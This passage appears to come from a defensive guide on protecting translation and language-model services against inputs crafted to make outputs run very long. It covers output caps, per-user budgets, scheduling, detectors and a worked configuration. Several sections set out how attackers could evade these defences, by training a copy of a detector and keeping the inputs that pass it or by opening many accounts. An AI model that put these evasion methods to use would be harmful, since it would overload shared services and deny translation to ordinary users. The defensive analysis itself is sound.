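Gu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of local limits, because an attacker can stay within each one and still overload the system. This weakness is especially important for translation systems that run a language model several times per request. Their total budget should cover every candidate translation and every comparison.

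The total should also include reasoning tokens. vLLM has a separate setting for the maximum number of these. Gu and colleagues cite a result in which instructing the model to reason briefly shortened responses by about 48%, but such an instruction is a much weaker control than a limit because the model can ignore it and a hostile user may be able to override it.

### Budgets and charges per user

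A limit on each request doesn't stop someone from sending many requests. A service therefore also needs limits per user, which should count output tokens, or decoder steps if it uses beam search, instead of requests.

The output length is unknown when a request arrives, so the service can reserve the full cap from the user's budget and return the unused part afterwards. For a normal output of 26 tokens, a cap of 72 reserves 46 tokens too many for a fraction of a second. A cap of 512 reserves 486 too many, so a customer who sends many sentences at once could hit their budget limit without using much computation. A tight output cap therefore also makes user budgets fairer.

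Charging for output tokens doesn't deter attackers when someone else pays. A website or app that pays for its visitors' translations can protect itself with a spending limit, but reaching the limit also stops translation for its other users.

Per-user budgets fail against someone who opens many accounts. Gu and colleagues tested this problem in a system that sends difficult images from small devices to a server. Adding a shared limit for all unverified users cut the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unverified users, up from 2.8%. A translation service would have different figures but face the same choice between protecting known customers and admitting new ones.

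### Scheduling by expected length

Operators can send requests that should produce short outputs to one group of servers and those that should produce long outputs to another. According to Gu and colleagues, this also saves capacity, because preparing every server for the longest possible request cuts the number of requests it can handle at once by a factor of four to eight.

An attacker's text seems likely to produce a short output but produces a long one, so the prediction fails when the service needs it. The scheduler therefore has to react when an output exceeds its expected length. For example, it could move a translation to a slow queue after 60 steps. Ordinary short requests would keep moving, but the few legitimate translations that are unusually long would take longer.

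Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine scheduling with a flexible output cap. Their system compares the running time, GPU use, memory, and input and output lengths of each finished request with those of earlier normal requests. Users whose requests look like attacks lose reputation and have to wait longer. Reputation also sets a soft cap:

$$L_u = L_{\min} + \frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

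Here $S_u$ is the user's reputation, $S_0$ is a new user's reputation, $L_{\max}$ is the general cap and $L_{\min}$ is twice the average output length. If outputs average 300 tokens and the general cap is 4,096, a user with half a new user's reputation gets a soft cap of 2,348. Once an output passes the soft cap, the system raises the end token's score, and raises it more if the output is repetitive.

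Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on six language models in a simulated service with ten users at a time. Under attack, the system completed more than four times as many ordinary requests per second as one that served requests in order of arrival, and they report improvements of up to nearly 500%. Without an attack, four of the six models also became somewhat faster. But Llama-70B completed 40% fewer ordinary requests per second (0.38 instead of 0.63), so their conclusion that normal performance stays comparable doesn't hold for that model.

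The ordinary tasks included mathematics, programming and general knowledge but no translation. The formula also gives a new user the full cap, and the system can assess a request only after the request has finished. The soft cap would therefore do little to stop an attacker who keeps opening accounts. Gu and colleagues surveyed defences and found none that its developers had tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

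### Decoding with a predicted length

A service can also check output length in advance with an autoregressive model, as it can with a non-autoregressive one. It could add a small length predictor to the encoder and cap the output at the predicted length plus a margin.

A manipulated source might fool the length predictor, so its predictions need an upper limit. A prediction that is too low also cuts off correct translations for ordinary users. A cap relative to the source length is cruder, but it is the better starting point because it has no network for an attacker to fool.

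### What the user should receive

When a limit stops a translation, the user should know that it is incomplete, because truncation can reverse the meaning. For example, "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht" is German for "Do not take the tablets", but without the last word it means "Take the tablets".

If the output was normal up to the cap, the service can return it with a clear warning and show the source beside it. If the output is a loop, the text before the loop may also be wrong, so an error message with the untranslated source is more useful. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, found that answers that reached the limit often contained no valid final result. For medical or legal text, an error is safer than a partial translation, whether or not the output loops.

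Programs that use the service need a code for "stopped at the output limit" that differs from the code for a temporary failure. Otherwise they may resend the text automatically, and a model with greedy decoding will reach the same limit again. A person can split the sentence or correct a typing error before resending the text.

### Detecting harmful inputs

Chen and colleagues propose a detector that stops harmful inputs before the first decoder step. They trained a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples, on the encoder's output. The encoder has to run anyway, so the check adds less than 1% overhead to a normal translation.

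For each of the three translation systems and each kind of change, the detector was trained on 80% of a set of 1,000 normal and 1,000 changed sentences and tested on the rest. It classified 87% of the test sentences correctly for structure changes on the AllenAI model and 98% to 100% in all other cases. Some of the reported values, such as 99.98%, can't come from a single test of this size, because one error in 400 sentences lowers the accuracy by 0.25 percentage points. They may be averages over many runs.

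The detector may also have learned to recognise edited sentences instead of long outputs. On the AllenAI model it detected every sentence with inserted characters, even though one to three insertions made the outputs only about 1.4 to 2 times as long on average. The test included no group of sentences with harmless typos, so it doesn't show how many ordinary customers the detector would reject for making one.

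All the changed sentences came from the same search method as the training examples. An attacker with a copy of the translation model could train a similar detector and keep only the long-output sentences that pass it. If the detector misses 13% of long-output sentences and its errors are independent, an attacker who has found 20 such sentences has a 94% chance that at least one evades it. The attacker could also include the detector's score in the search and look directly for sentences it accepts.

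Detectors for reasoning models have done badly against new attacks. In the ReasoningBomb results that Gu and colleagues cite, the puzzles evaded an input detector in 99.8% of cases, an output detector in 98.7%, and a combination of both in 98.4%. These detectors differ from the one for translation, so the rates don't carry over, but the results show that a detector can fail almost completely on attacks its developers did not anticipate.

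*Breaking the Loop* presents a detector that checks a language model's internal values for repetition during generation. Each check takes 0.36 milliseconds. The detector was right 95.24% of the time on average and raised false alarms on 2.59% of normal outputs, but on two Llama 2 models it found only 50% and 60% of the loops. It also starts only after about 400 tokens, so it would never run on a translation capped at 72 tokens.

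Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 long outputs are loops, a detector with those average rates would find 83 of them and wrongly stop about 2,590 normal outputs, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. A service can reduce the harm from these errors by sending suspicious requests to a slow queue or lowering their cap instead of refusing them.

Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a database of texts that have already caused long outputs, which works best against attackers who send similar texts repeatedly. They propose reusing the stored results of processing the input, but this saves a translation model little computation because most of it goes into generating the output. Storing the output would avoid repeating the whole translation, but an attacker could defeat an exact match by changing one more letter. Liu and colleagues also recommend searching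 for attacks internally and training the model on those found.

### Proving a limit

In 2019, Wang and colleagues tried to prove that no small change to an input could lengthen the output. They wrote the network's calculations as linear equations and inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for choices such as which token has the highest score. A solver then searched for a slightly changed input for which the end token never has the highest score at any step up to a chosen length. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the output must end by that length.

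The model was tiny, with a decoder that used 32 internal values. It read images containing one to three handwritten digits and wrote the digits as a caption. The solver had 30 minutes per image. For very small changes to the pixels, it proved that the caption could not become longer than the correct one. For larger changes, it often ran out of time without reaching an answer.

The method is far from practical for translation. It needs a yes-or-no variable for each token in the vocabulary at each step, so a model with 65,001 tokens and 512 steps would need about 33 million of these variables alone. A Transformer's attention also multiplies values that all depend on the input, which linear equations cannot represent exactly. An output cap already guarantees a maximum length, so formal verification would be useful only for proving that outputs stay within a lower maximum without cutting any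 translation off.

### A worked configuration

For example, a service might translate customer messages from French to English with a dedicated model. One GPU handles 16 sentences at a time with continuous batching and greedy decoding, and each step takes 10 milliseconds, so the service can generate 1,600 tokens per second. A typical sentence has 24 source tokens and 26 output tokens, while the old cap was 512 output tokens.

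| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per sentence | 3 × source tokens + 10, at most 200 | 82 tokens for the typical sentence |
| Longest source sentence | 130 tokens, then split | most translations stay below 200 |
| Cap per message | 1,000 output tokens | stops many short pieces from adding up |
| Repetition | pattern of up to 8 tokens, 6 occurrences | ends most loops early |
| Decoding time per sentence | 5 seconds | 200 steps normally take 2 seconds |
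| Budget per account | 6,000 output tokens a minute | one of the 16 places, used constantly |
| All new accounts together | 48,000 output tokens a minute | leaves half the capacity for others |

The constant of 10 in the first row helps very short sources. The longest possible output for a typical sentence is now about three times its normal length, down from 20 times. An attacker now needs more than 19 runaway translations a second to fill all 16 places, up from about three, and one account's budget covers only about 73 a minute. An attacker could still use up the capacity set aside for new accounts, which would delay genuine new customers.

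These values are a starting point, and the operator should check them before and after they go live:

1. Confirm the cap by blocking the end token, with the repetition rule off. A 24-token source should stop after 82 steps and a 100-token source after 200. Then close the connection during a long translation and confirm that the GPU stops working on it.

2. Translate at least 30,000 ordinary sentences with the old and new settings and read every translation that the new limits changed. If they cut off no correct translation, the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence, if the sentences are a random sample). Otherwise, raise the limit responsible.

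3. Repeat the search for long outputs against the complete service, including texts that avoid exact repetition. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) reports a stall rate alongside its measure of excess length. For a translator, the lengthening factor and the share of outputs that reach the cap serve the same purpose.

4. Mix long requests into normal traffic and measure how long the ordinary ones wait. *Chatter Attack* used 10% hostile requests at a constant 20 requests a minute. A translation service should also try 1% and 3%, at its own busiest load, with the limits on and off.

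5. Send a text that reaches each limit and check what the customer sees. The warning must survive in every app that displays the translation, and no program should resend the text automatically.

6. Record the share of outputs that reach a limit each day, by language pair and account. A sudden rise can come from an attack, a new kind of customer text or a faulty model update.

The operator should repeat these checks after changing the model, its vocabulary or the serving software. Adding Chinese-Russian to the service would require new measurements and probably a higher multiple, and the fixed cap of 200 would then provide most of the protection.
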